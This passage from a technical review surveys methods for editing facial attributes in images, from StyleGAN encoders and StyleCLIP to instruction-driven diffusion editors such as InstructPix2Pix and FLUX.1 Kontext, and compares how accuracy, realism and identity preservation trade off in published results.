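A longer code can reproduce a photograph more closely. When Wu and colleagues optimised codes for real portraits, the copies were most accurate in S, less so in W+ and least accurate in W. The order was reversed for how natural the edited pictures looked. During training, StyleGAN only receives codes that the mapping network produces. Optimisation in a larger space can find a code that reproduces the photograph but that the mapping network would never produce, and a small change to that code can create visible faults.

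Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, tested this explanation by building an encoder, e4e, that stays close to W. It outputs one base code and a small offset for each remaining layer:

(w, w + Δ₁, …, w + Δ₁₇)

One loss penalises large offsets. A discriminator compares the encoder's codes with genuine ones from the mapping network, which pushes each code towards W. The encoder learns only the base code for the first 20,000 training steps, then gains one more offset every 2,000 steps. The table compares e4e with an encoder that had neither restriction. Its last two rows give the results from 87 people who saw pairs of pictures and chose the more realistic one.

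| Measure, for faces | Unrestricted encoder | e4e |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among a photograph's 18 codes | 324.76 | 20.18 |
| Difference between copy and photograph (LPIPS) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| FID of the edited pictures (lower is better) | 62.46 | 81.08 |
| Preferred among unedited copies | 43.67% | 56.33% |
| Preferred among edited pictures | 14.33% | 85.67% |

The e4e copies were less accurate, but survey participants strongly preferred the edits made from them. FID gave the opposite ranking. Tov and colleagues argue that FID also reacts to inaccurate copying. For example, if a system added a realistic beard to every man, its FID would get worse even though each picture might look real. Participants judged only realism, so the survey doesn't show whether the e4e edits still looked like the person in the photograph. A less accurate copy is likely to lose some likeness.

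The trade-off is gradual. Mixing the codes from an unrestricted encoder and e4e gave intermediate results, so a user can choose how much accuracy to give up. Wu and colleagues reached a compromise by using an encoder to find a starting point in S and then optimising the code for only 50 steps instead of a few thousand. This removed most of the encoder's errors without making the code hard to edit.

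### Curved paths: StyleFlow

InterFaceGAN moves every face in the same direction. *StyleFlow* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead follows a path that depends on the individual face. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts one distribution of numbers into another and can also run in reverse. The flow, Φ, turns a neutral code z and an attribute list a into a StyleGAN code w. For faces, the list has 17 numbers covering traits such as age, expression, head pose and lighting.

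An edit runs the flow backwards and then forwards:

w_t = Φ(Φ⁻¹(w₀, a₀), a_t)

For the studio portrait, w₀ is the code from inversion and a₀ lists the woman's current attributes, as estimated by a classifier. The reverse pass removes these attributes and leaves a neutral code. The forward pass then adds the attributes in a_t, which match a₀ except that the age is seventy. Training makes the neutral codes follow the same normal distribution whatever the attributes are, so ideally they contain no information about age. Fader Networks are also trained to remove the attribute from the code, but StyleFlow does this without retraining the image generator.

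The flow is continuous, so a network computes the direction in which the code should move at every point, and a differential equation solver adds up these small movements. The resulting path can curve, and it can differ between two women who are both aged by forty years. Abdal and colleagues report that this method separates attributes and preserves identity better than moving in straight lines, though they acknowledge that straight lines already produce good results.

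### Directions from text: StyleCLIP

All these methods depend on a classifier or a set of example faces for each attribute. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a written description instead. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the text fits the image. StyleCLIP uses this similarity in three ways.

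The simplest is to optimise the code for one photograph and one text t, starting from the inverted code w_s:

min_w  D_CLIP(G(w), t) + λ_L2 ‖w − w_s‖₂ + λ_ID L_ID(w)

D_CLIP measures how badly the picture fits the text. The second term keeps the code near its starting point, and L_ID increases as the face embedding moves away from the original person's. One edit took 98 seconds, and the results were sensitive to the weights.

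To make edits faster, the team trained a small network, the mapper, for each text prompt. Training took 10 to 12 hours, after which an edit took 75 milliseconds. The mapper can produce a different step for every face, but for prompts such as "purple hair" and "curly hair", the steps for different faces were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.84. A single direction therefore seems to account for most of the change, at least for these edits, which limits what a face-specific path like StyleFlow's can add.

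The third method therefore calculates a single direction for all faces. The difference between the CLIP codes of two descriptions, such as a face and a face with grey hair, gives a direction in CLIP's space. The software averages many wordings of each description to make this direction more stable. It then determines which channels of S change a picture in that direction and combines them into a direction Δs, so that G(s + αΔs) is the edited picture. Preparing the generator takes four hours, after which each edit takes 72 milliseconds and a new text needs no further training. The user can adjust the strength of the edit, α, and how strictly it leaves other attributes alone.

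### Diffusion Autoencoders

The noise in a diffusion model is as large as the picture, so the model has no short list of numbers in which to look for an age direction. Diffusion Autoencoders (DiffAE) add one by using an encoder to compress the photograph into a semantic code c, which the denoising network receives at every step, as Huang and colleagues explain in the AttDiff-GAN paper.

The noise is the other half of the representation. At step t the network predicts the noise ε in the current picture x_t, and from this follows an estimate of the clean picture:

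x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) ε) / √a_t

The next, slightly cleaner picture is

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} x̂₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) ε

The number a_t is close to 1 for a clean picture and close to 0 for pure noise. Since these steps involve no randomness, the software can also run them in reverse, from the photograph to the noise. This is inversion for a diffusion model, and it yields the noise x_T from which the model would rebuild the photograph.

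The edit is the same as in InterFaceGAN. A linear classifier trained on images with and without the attribute gives the direction n, the code becomes c + αn, and the model denoises x_T again with the new code. x_T can preserve details that c doesn't contain. A later version for video adds separate encoders for identity and facial landmarks, which help keep the person consistent from frame to frame.

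### Later uses and criticisms

Some later work has used latent directions to produce faces of people who don't exist. In *GANalyzer*, Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) generated about 100,000 faces with StyleGAN3 and found that a classifier labelled more than 77% of them happy and only around 3% angry. Angry women made up less than 1%. They changed the latent codes to build a dataset of happy, neutral and angry faces that was more varied in apparent age, gender and race.

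Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, needed pairs of faces that differed in one attribute to find out which differences affect FID. They started with 1,427 StyleGAN2 faces and edited 12 attributes. For each attribute, they chose whichever of three tools best preserved the rest of the face: linear directions, StyleCLIP, or a diffusion model that repainted part of the picture. Neither project had to preserve a real person's likeness, so both avoided the difficulties of inversion.

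The criticisms are more serious for editing photographs. *L2M-GAN* (2021) points out that a generator trained for another purpose may not have the best latent space for editing. It adds that labels can only help to separate the attributes that are labelled, which leaves out identity and lighting. Huang and colleagues object that the directions are fixed and rarely at right angles to each other, so moving along one changes other traits. In their comparison, making people younger or older with DiffAE and two StyleGAN-based methods also altered unrelated parts of the picture.

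Making the attribute directions perpendicular would not be enough to solve this problem. In StyleGAN's W space, Shen and colleagues found that the directions for age and eyeglasses were almost perpendicular, yet ageing a face could still add glasses. The generator had learned an age direction that already included glasses, and subtracting the eyeglasses direction made hardly any difference. AttDiff-GAN therefore keeps DiffAE's inversion and denoising but replaces the move along n with its trained editing network.

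## How do written instructions edit a face?

StyleCLIP accepts text but uses it only to choose among faces that StyleGAN can already generate. Most current editors are instead built on a text-to-image diffusion model, which learns from captioned pictures of every kind to turn noise into a picture that fits a description. A user can type "make her older" without anyone having prepared an age direction. The basic model has no input for an existing photograph, so an editor needs an added way to accept one.

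### Four ways to bring in a photograph

The simplest is partial noising, also known by the name of one method, SDEdit. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing*, describe the procedure. The software adds noise to the photograph x₀ up to an intermediate step s, and the model then removes the noise while following a new description:

x_s = √a_s x₀ + √(1 − a_s) ε

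As before, a_s is close to 1 for a clean picture and ε is random noise. With a_s = 0.9, the photograph has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32, so the woman in the studio portrait keeps her features but may hardly age. With a_s = 0.1, the weights are reversed, and the model can draw an old woman but has little information about the original woman's features.

Deterministic inversion, which DiffAE uses, replaces the random noise with noise calculated from the photograph. In the version of this method, DDIM, that Huang and colleagues use for AttDiff-GAN, each backward step is

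x_t = √a_t x̂₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε(x_{t−1})

During inversion, the network predicts the noise from the cleaner picture x_{t−1}, because the noisier x_t doesn't exist yet. When denoising, it predicts the noise from x_t instead, so the two predictions differ slightly and the reconstruction is approximate. To edit with text, the software inverts the portrait using a description of the woman as she is, then denoises the result using a description of her at seventy. Any error in the inversion can carry over into the edit.

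Masked inpainting protects part of the photograph directly. A mask m is 1 where the picture may change and 0 elsewhere, and after every denoising step the software combines two pictures:

x_{t−1} = m · x_edit + (1 − m) · x_source

Here x_source is the original photograph with the amount of noise that belongs to that step. With a mask over the hair, the model can make the hair blond while the face still comes from the photograph. Ageing is harder because the mask has to cover the face. *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition* (Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues, 2024) added a depth map, an estimate of each point's distance from the camera, to preserve the shape of the face. This worked well for small regions, but masking the whole face to change its expression often produced a random face.

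The remaining approach is to train the model to take the photograph as an additional input. This requires no mask or inversion, but it requires training examples that show photographs before and after an edit. StarGAN and its successors were designed to avoid the need for such pairs.

### InstructPix2Pix: manufacturing the missing pairs

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) used other models to make the training examples for *InstructPix2Pix*. They first wrote an instruction and a new caption for each of 700 captions of real images. For the caption "girl with horse at sunset", the instruction was to change the background to a city. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model, on these 700 examples and used it to generate 454,445 more.

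Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures. Two similar captions normally give unrelated pictures, even when only one word differs. To prevent this, the team used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses some of the first picture's attention weights when generating the second. These weights largely determine the layout. Replacing a horse with a dragon needs less reuse than changing a colour, so the team generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, with random amounts of reuse. They then used CLIP scores to select pairs in which the two pictures were similar enough overall, each picture fit its caption, and the change between the pictures matched the change between the captions. They kept at most four pairs for each edit.

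The editor is Stable Diffusion with extra input channels for the photograph. The weights on these channels start at zero, so training begins with a working image generator, which gradually learns to use the photograph. Training took about 25 hours on eight graphics processors, and one edit took nine seconds. Although the model trained only on generated image pairs, it could edit real photographs.

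### Two guidance scales

InstructPix2Pix has two controls besides the text, one for the influence of the photograph and one for the influence of the instruction. They extend classifier-free guidance, a common technique in which a diffusion model predicts the noise with and without a condition and exaggerates the difference. During training, the team left out the photograph in 5% of examples, the instruction in another 5% and both in a further 5%. The finished model can therefore make three predictions at each step, which it combines as

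ẽ = e(∅, ∅) + s_I [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

I is the photograph, T is the instruction and ∅ marks a missing input. The first bracket is the change in the prediction due to the photograph, and the second is the further change due to the instruction. If both scales are 1, everything cancels except e(I, T), the ordinary prediction. Setting s_T to 7.5 multiplies the effect of the instruction by 7.5. Both predictions in the second bracket use the photograph, so their difference represents what "make her older" adds to this particular woman.

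Brooks and colleagues got their best results with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5. The table shows what these settings should do to the studio portrait.

| Text scale s_T | Image scale s_I | Likely result of "make her older" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | Nearly the same portrait, with slight signs of age |
| 7.5 | 1.2 | A visibly older woman in the same pose |
| 15 | 1.2 | Exaggerated ageing, with changes to her features or surroundings |
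| 7.5 | 1.0 | Strong ageing and a weaker resemblance to the portrait |
| 7.5 | 2.2 | A close match to the portrait, with little ageing |

The text scale s_T and the image scale s_I work against each other. When Brooks and colleagues held s_T at 7.5 and raised s_I from 1.0 to 2.2, the results matched the input more closely but followed the instruction less. For edits of equal strength, InstructPix2Pix preserved more of the input than SDEdit. Brooks and colleagues measured both edit strength and similarity to the input with CLIP, but CLIP compares the general content of pictures. A face embedding would have been a stricter test of whether an edited face still showed the same person.

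No single setting of the scales suited every picture, so the team adjusted them for each example. The model sometimes changed far more than the instruction asked for or failed to isolate the right object. It also reproduced associations between profession and gender when told to make people look like doctors or flight attendants.

### What newer editors changed

Black Forest Labs, whose founders include several of the people behind Stable Diffusion, released a successor in June 2025. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes the desired picture x with noise ε along a straight line:

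z_t = (1 − t) x + t ε

The network v learns the direction of that line by minimising

L = E[‖v(z_t, t, y, c) − (ε − x)‖²]

where y is the source photograph and c the instruction. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and follows the line backwards. The loss still requires a finished edit x for every photograph y. The team "collect and curate millions of relational pairs" but don't explain where they came from.

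The model differs from InstructPix2Pix mainly in how it takes in the photograph. It divides a compressed version of each picture into small pieces, called tokens, and appends the photograph's tokens to those of the picture it is generating. Each token has a position (i, h, w), where h and w give its place in the picture and i is 0 for the new picture and 1 for the photograph. The network can therefore use any part of the photograph to generate any part of the result, which should help when a head turns or a face moves across the frame. The team also tried stacking the two pictures as channels, much as InstructPix2Pix does, but got worse results in early experiments.

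To test the system, Batifol and colleagues collected 1,026 requests based on 108 images. In human ratings, two Kontext versions did best at local edits, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 did best at edits to the whole picture. When a person had to stay recognisable, Kontext also had the highest face-embedding similarity of the models compared. Likeness could still depend on small details of wording. In one example, the model changed a woman's dress, a painting and the text on a television but kept her identity. When the prompt also asked for a red tablecloth and slightly warmer light, the woman in the result was noticeably a different person.

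The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that represents the photograph in two ways. A multimodal language model processes the photograph and the instruction together and produces features that describe their meaning. An autoencoder separately encodes the visual detail. The team found that the language model's features helped the system follow instructions, while the autoencoder's helped it preserve the picture. For "make her hair blond", the language model's features help identify the hair, and the autoencoder's carry the exact shape of her eyes.

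The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model that generates and edits pictures. Before an edit, a second language model can rewrite the user's request into a form the editor handles better. After the main training, reinforcement learning adjusts the editor with two rewards, one for following the instruction and one for keeping the rest of the picture consistent with the original. These correspond roughly to AttGAN's classification and reconstruction losses, but the rewards come from models trained on human preferences. The second reward suits a change of hair colour better than ageing, because ageing alters most of the face but should leave the person recognisable.

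*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests Qwen-Image-2.1, which existed by October 2026, alongside ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and other editors. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a general move towards single models that both generate and edit images, with a multimodal language model to interpret the request. Google and OpenAI approached this combination by starting with the language model. Batifol and colleagues describe Gemini's image generator, the line now known as Nano Banana, and GPT-Image as systems embedded in multimodal language models, which makes editing part of a conversation. Neither company has published its design in as much detail as Black Forest Labs and Alibaba have.

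The source photograph can also limit the quality of the result. *DuET* (2026) tested this by removing the photograph from a diffusion editor's inputs for part of the denoising, which raised the image quality score from 7.65 to as much as 8.38. But removing it early, so that only the instruction remained, lowered the score for carrying out the edit from 7.91 to as low as 0.61. An instruction such as "Make her older" describes only the change, not the rest of the picture. Keeping the photograph and replacing the instruction with a full description of the desired result improved both scores, to 8.14 for the edit and 8.18 for quality.

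### Identity adapters

Some systems preserve a person's likeness with an identity adapter, a separate component that converts a photograph of a face into a short list of tokens and feeds them to a text-to-image model alongside the text. The general design comes from IP-Adapter, which works with pictures of anything. Versions for faces, such as InstantID and PuLID, start from a network trained to represent identity, so the tokens carry much the same information as a face embedding. The model can then draw the person in a new scene without copying any particular photograph.

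An adapter can preserve the likeness so strongly that the edit fails. Banerjee and colleagues compared InstantID with their own masked inpainting, using LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether each requested attribute was present. LLaVA detected eyeglasses in only 5.8% of InstantID's results, against 100% for inpainting, and old age in 49% against 98%. InstantID usually returned something close to the original face. It did better than inpainting on some attributes, including bangs, at 86% against 61%. These percentages are rough, since LLaVA was correct only 59.3% of the time on about 2,500 unedited photographs with known labels, but its errors can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for eyeglasses.

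A likely cause is that the identity tokens also encode attributes. If they represent a woman with bare eyes and young skin, an instruction to change either one conflicts with them. Fader Networks dealt with a similar conflict by removing the attribute from the code, while a newer method leaves it there and edits it.

### Latent-Identity Tuning

Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, change the identity tokens before they reach the image generator. A single change that gives a man a beard should give him the same beard in every picture generated from the new tokens, whether he is on a beach or in a spacecraft.

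The method leaves the adapter and the image generator unchanged. The adapter produces its tokens with a Q-Former, a network in which each token gathers information through its own learned query. Some tokens respond mainly to the eyes, others to the nose or lips, and these roles are the same across people. To find the tokens for the lips, the team crudely pasted another person's lips onto a photograph and recorded which tokens changed most. Five to ten pairs of original and edited photographs were enough. For traits spread over the whole face, such as freckles, they trained a linear classifier on each token and kept the tokens that predicted the trait with at least 70% accuracy.

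They then looked for semantic directions among the selected tokens, much as InterFaceGAN does in a GAN. The normal of a support vector machine's boundary worked better for subtle traits such as rosy cheeks, while the difference between the average tokens of people with and without the trait worked better for beards and baldness. Both methods rely on CelebA's labels, including its unreliable label for baldness.

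If z is the list of numbers to edit, z̄ its average over many people and v a direction of length 1, the edit is

e = (z − z̄) + αv

z′ = z̄ + e · ‖z − z̄‖ / ‖e‖

The second line restores the original distance from the average face. Suppose z − z̄ = (3, 4), which has length 5. Adding 2 along v = (1, 0) gives (5, 4), which has length 6.4, so the method shrinks it back to length 5, at (3.9, 3.1). The face moves towards the trait without becoming more unusual overall, which should keep the tokens in a range that the generator can handle.

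The benchmark used 20 people from FFHQ. Each person received five basic edits, such as adding a beard or glasses or changing gender, and seven advanced edits, such as freckles, arched eyebrows and pale skin, for a total of 100 basic and 140 advanced edits. Each method generated 13 pictures per edit, in different scenes. The comparison included two older identity-editing methods, PreciseControl and Weights2Weights, and FLUX.1 Kontext used in two ways. Kontext either changed the face and the scene together or edited the portrait first and then generated the scenes from the result.

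| Method | Identity consistency (basic / advanced) | Edit carried out (basic / advanced) | Scene matches text (basic / advanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseControl | 0.25 / – | 0.66 / – | 0.75 / – |
| Weights2Weights | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.22 |
| Kontext, one step | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| Kontext, two steps | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
| Identity tuning with Omni-ID | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
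| Identity tuning with PuLID | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.86 |

Two-step Kontext was slightly more consistent than identity tuning but carried out fewer edits. Consistency here is the average similarity among the 13 edited faces, so a method can score well by producing the same wrong person every time. A user study tested likeness to the original, with 250 comparisons between identity tuning and three rival methods. Against two-step Kontext, participants judged that identity tuning preserved the person better 70% of the time, and they preferred its results overall 83% of the time. Garibi and colleagues also saw Kontext alter skin that the request didn't mention. Kontext dates from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how identity tuning would perform against the newest editors.

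Identity tuning also solves a somewhat different problem from photo editing, because it generates new pictures of a changed person. Someone adding a beard to a holiday photograph usually wants the rest of the photograph to stay the same.

### Text, labels and sliders

Text can describe far more edits than the other kinds of control. Kontext could follow the request "remove the thing from her face", although CelebA has no label for an object covering a woman's face. The table compares text with the other kinds of control.

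| Control | Available changes | Control over degree | Repeating the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label (StarGAN) | Labelled attributes | None | Same picture |
| Slider along a semantic direction (InterFaceGAN) | Attributes with a known direction | Continuous | Same picture |
| Written instruction (InstructPix2Pix) | Anything the model can interpret | Wording and guidance scales | New picture for each random seed |
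| Slider on identity tokens (Latent-Identity Tuning) | Attributes with a known direction, or parts of another face | Continuous | New pictures of the same edited person |

Words are much less precise about degree. "Older" could mean five years or forty, and "slightly older" still doesn't specify how many. Raising the text scale strengthens the whole instruction, but no setting corresponds to ten years. Some changes, such as a particular nose shape, are hard to describe in words, which is one reason Garibi and colleagues work with directions and pasted patches.

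Edits also vary with the random seed, which determines the starting noise, so InstructPix2Pix can produce many different edits from the same photograph and instruction. This helps a user who wants a choice of hairstyles, whereas StarGAN produces a single standard blonde. However, a user can't predict much about the next attempt from one good result. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but only with the same wording and settings.

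Several recent methods try to combine written instructions with continuous control. Kontinuous Kontext and SliderEdit, both from 2026 and cited by Garibi and colleagues, let a user write an instruction and then adjust its strength.

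## How is an edit scored, and what do accuracy, realism and likeness cost one another?

Strengthening an edit makes the requested trait more visible and usually makes the person harder to recognise. Researchers need several scores to measure this trade-off, because an editor can score well on one by failing at another. For example, an editor could preserve every face perfectly by returning each portrait unchanged, or deliver blond hair every time by always producing the same blond person.

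### Four measurements

Attribute accuracy is the share of edited images in which a separate classifier finds the requested trait. The survey by Liu and colleagues defines it as

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[c(x′) = l*]

where x′ is an edited image, c(x′) is the classifier's label for it, l* is the requested label and N is the number of images. The bracket counts as 1 when the two labels match and as 0 otherwise. The score includes the classifier's own mistakes, and because it is yes-or-no, a caricature of old age counts as much as a convincing one.

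Free-form instructions have no fixed list of labels, so researchers use CLIP to compare the picture with the text, or use a multimodal language model to check whether the edit worked. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score six editors. Gemini gave one picture 0.8 out of 1 even though the hair colour had changed and the instruction mentioned only the hairstyle, so the team counts such over-edits separately in a matrix.

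The usual measure of realism is FID. An image classifier called Inception-v3 converts every edited picture and every real photograph into a list of numbers. FID then compares the averages of the two sets, μ, and their covariances, Σ, which describe how the numbers vary together:

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

The letters g and r stand for generated and real, and Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If each picture is described by a single number, the formula reduces to (μ_g − μ_r)² + (σ_g − σ_r)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real pictures average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the edited pictures average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

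FID scores a whole set of pictures, so it can't identify a bad one. It also rises with any difference from the real photographs, even one the user asked for. Tov and colleagues give the example of an edit that puts a realistic beard on every man.

Researchers can check whether the rest of the picture stayed the same by applying the accuracy formula to the non-target attributes and counting how many kept their labels. This misses anything without a label, such as a mole or the pattern on a blouse. PSNR compares the pixels of the original and edited pictures, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network computes from them. Both include unlabelled details, but they need a boundary between what should change and what shouldn't. That boundary is clear for eyeglasses but much less clear for ageing, which affects the whole face.

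Identity preservation is usually the cosine similarity of two face embeddings. If F(x) is the embedding of the portrait and F(x′) that of the edited version, then

similarity = F(x) · F(x′) / (‖F(x)‖ ‖F(x′)‖)

The cosine similarity of the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The embeddings most often come from ArcFace, a face recognition network from 2019.

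Embedding similarity only loosely matches how people judge identity. In *FED-Bench* (2026), a test of facial expression editing, ArcFace agreed with human judgments of identity better than the other measures computed from the face region. But all of these measures had agreement rates between 0.54 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5.

The likeness score also depends on the comparison photograph. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) notes that pose and gaze affect embeddings, so comparing a generated portrait with the photograph used to generate it inflates the score. *Meta-LoRA* instead averages the portrait's similarity to other photographs of the person. An edited photograph normally keeps its original pose, so comparing it with the original should inflate the score at least as much.

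Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, average the embeddings of several photographs into a single reference. They report both the mean similarity and the share of outputs that pass each of a range of thresholds, because a few complete failures may not show in the average. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which describes a system for transferring one person's face to another person's performance, compares each result with 24 photographs that the system never received. It also scores a real photograph of the person in the same way, and then against pictures of someone else, to show what good and bad scores look like for that person.

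Nair and colleagues score each edit by its highest similarity to any photograph in a separate reference collection, but they edited only CelebA photographs that already scored above 0.95 against that collection. CelebA contains thousands of near-identical pairs, so the closest reference may often be almost the same picture as the unedited original.

### AttDiff-GAN: editing with a GAN, drawing with diffusion

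Huang and colleagues published detailed accuracy and realism results for AttDiff-GAN, but no likeness scores. Their system combines a GAN with a diffusion model, and the two are hard to train together. A GAN's discriminator evaluates a finished output in one step, whereas a diffusion model needs many steps to finish a picture. Passing the discriminator's corrections back through all those steps would take too much computation and make training unstable. The team therefore applies the discriminator to features, the intermediate numbers inside the editing network, and uses the diffusion model to generate the picture.

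Making the woman in the studio portrait look old takes four steps:

1. The software inverts the portrait into the noise x_T, as DiffAE does.
2. A network produces a style code for "old". PriorMapper makes one from random noise and the portrait itself, while RefineExtractor takes one from a reference photograph of an old person.
3. The editing network converts the portrait into features f. A module called the Translator uses the style code to adjust the average and spread of these features, and the remaining layers turn the result into a new semantic code.
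4. The diffusion model denoises x_T again, guided by the new code.

The discriminator has a separate output for each attribute value. For this edit, the adversarial loss is

L_adv = 2 log D_young(f) + log(1 − D_old(f_old)) + log(1 − D_young(f_back))

Here f_old stands for the edited features and f_back for the same features after the Translator makes them young again. The discriminator learns to accept the real features f and reject f_old and f_back, while the editor learns to make the discriminator accept both. The real examples for the "old" output come from photographs of old people elsewhere in the dataset.

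Huang and colleagues took the diffusion model and most of the editing network from DiffAE and left them unchanged. They trained the new parts on 27,176 CelebA-HQ images at 256 by 256 pixels and tested the system on 2,824 others. The test covered six edits: adding and removing a smile, making people look younger and older, and changing apparent gender in both directions. The table gives the results without reference photographs.

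| System | Average FID | Average accuracy | Accuracy, making older | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFGI | 48.66 | 87.13% | 81.34% | 0.083 |
| StyleRes | 40.79 | 91.46% | 82.84% | 0.055 |
| DiffAE | 34.06 | 91.60% | 92.22% | 3.328 |
| SDGAN | 33.59 | 86.99% | 74.86% | 0.030 |
| BSGAN | 33.34 | 83.45% | 75.05% | 0.015 |
| InterGAN | 32.58 | 94.09% | 92.63% | 0.053 |
| VecGAN++ | 31.08 | 92.56% | 82.50% | 0.284 |
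| AttDiff-GAN | 27.96 | 96.56% | 86.58% | 4.842 |

AttDiff-GAN had the lowest FID for all six edits and the highest accuracy for all but making people older, where InterGAN and DiffAE were about six points more accurate. DiffAE wrongly added eyeglasses to some of these faces. Glasses and age are correlated in CelebA-HQ, so a classifier trained on it may have treated the glasses as a sign of age, although HFGI and StyleRes also added glasses and scored about ten points lower. With reference photographs, AttDiff-GAN's average FID (28.03) and accuracy (96.36%) were almost the same, and SDGAN narrowly beat it at making people older.

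The better scores come with slower editing. All the GANs took less than 0.3 seconds per edit, and the fastest was about 320 times as fast as AttDiff-GAN. The text-driven editors in the comparison, InstructPix2Pix and the newer I-CLIP, were slightly slower than AttDiff-GAN, at 5.5 to 5.8 seconds. Huang and colleagues compared those two only by eye, because the instruction and guidance scales had to be tuned for each image.

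The classifier used to score the edits was right about only 95.0% of the real test photographs. Its labels therefore matched the requested ones for AttDiff-GAN's edited faces slightly more often than they matched the existing ones for real faces. This comparison is rough because the two rates may not cover the same attributes, but it would make sense for a system trained to get the right labels from a classifier to produce more clear-cut examples than real photographs. AttDiff-GAN's 2.5-point lead over InterGAN is also small compared with the classifier's 5% error rate.

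By this measure, AttDiff-GAN was 100% accurate at changing the women in the test into men. The tables don't include face-embedding similarity, so they can't be used to judge whether any of the men resembled the original women. The evidence that clothes, hair and background were preserved comes mainly from example pictures.

### What happens when a loss is missing

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of AttDiff-GAN without one of its three losses. The last three columns give the accuracy for each pair of edits.

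| Version | Average FID | Average accuracy | Add / remove smile | Younger / older | To male / to female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.96 | 96.56% | 99% / 97% | 96% / 87% | 100% / 100% |
| No classification loss | 29.48 | 95.27% | 99% / 96% | 95% / 83% | 100% / 99% |
| No adversarial loss | 69.71 | 48.40% | 98% / 96% | 31% / 52% | 5% / 9% |
| No reconstruction loss | 53.99 | 27.65% | 24% / 21% | 18% / 56% | 14% / 33% |

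Removing the reconstruction loss lowered edit accuracy to about 28% and made the pictures blurry, which suggests that preserving a face does not simply compete with changing it. Huang and colleagues suspect that, without this constraint, the editor found changes that satisfied the classifier used in training but didn't give the face the requested trait. This would resemble an adversarial attack, in which small alterations cause a network to misjudge an image. The changes didn't satisfy the separate classifier used for testing, which works on the finished picture.

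Without the adversarial loss, smile edits still worked, since they involve only a small part of the face. Gender edits, which require many features to change together, almost always failed, apparently because the classification and reconstruction losses gave too little guidance. Removing the classification loss had little effect, probably because the discriminator's separate outputs for "old", "male" and so on already enforce the attribute.

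These experiments show that an editor must be optimised for accuracy, realism and preservation at the same time. The trade-offs between them are easier to see in a finished system with an adjustable edit strength.

### How likeness falls as an edit strengthens

GANalyzer, the 2023 tool by Fard and colleagues, has such a control. It averages the latent codes of many generated faces with the target trait and gives this average, m, more weight in the code of the face to be edited:

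z′ = αm + Vb

The term Vb represents the details of the individual face, and α sets the strength. The team edited 10,000 generated faces, then used classifiers to check the trait and a recognition system to compare each edited face with its original.

| Edit | Strength α | Target trait found | Still matched to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black | 1.5 | 16.2% | 84.7% |
| | 2.0 | 76.6% | 79.6% |
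| | 2.5 | 98.4% | 29.2% |
| Woman to man | 2.5 | 94.4% | 79.7% |
| | 3.0 | 99.4% | 53.1% |
| | 4.0 | 99.6% | 41.9% |
| Happy to angry | 2.0 | 38.5% | 98.9% |
| | 2.5 | 65.2% | 84.7% |
| | 3.0 | 81.1% | 57.2% |

As an edit gets stronger, each added point of accuracy comes with a much larger loss of identity. In the change from White to Black, the first increase in strength raised accuracy by 60 points and lowered identity by 5, while the second raised accuracy by 22 points and lowered identity by 50. In the change from woman to man, going from α = 3 to α = 4 added almost no accuracy but lowered identity by 11 points. Ageing showed a similar pattern. After an average increase of 8.5 years, 96.3% of the faces still matched, compared with 63.8% after an increase of 12.1 years.

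Changing men to women sacrificed much less likeness. At the highest strength, the classifier labelled 97.1% of the results as women, and 92.8% still matched. Entanglement may explain part of the difference. Fard and colleagues found that the male direction also made faces angrier and older, while the female direction changed little else.

All of these faces came out of a GAN in the first place, so none of the lost likeness was due to inversion.

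### The same exchange in diffusion editors

Hu and colleagues compared six diffusion-based methods on CelebA faces in 2026. They describe editing as minimising a sum of two terms:

L_align + λ L_preserve

The first term falls as the picture fits the request better, and the second grows with unwanted changes. A large λ preserves more and edits less. The team measured fit to the prompt with CLIP and identity with ArcFace to see how existing methods balance editing and preservation.

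| Method | Fit to prompt | Identity similarity | FID | Prompt satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragFlow | 0.55 | 0.98 | 50.1 | 65% |
| Mask-guided (the team's own) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 70.4 | 75% |
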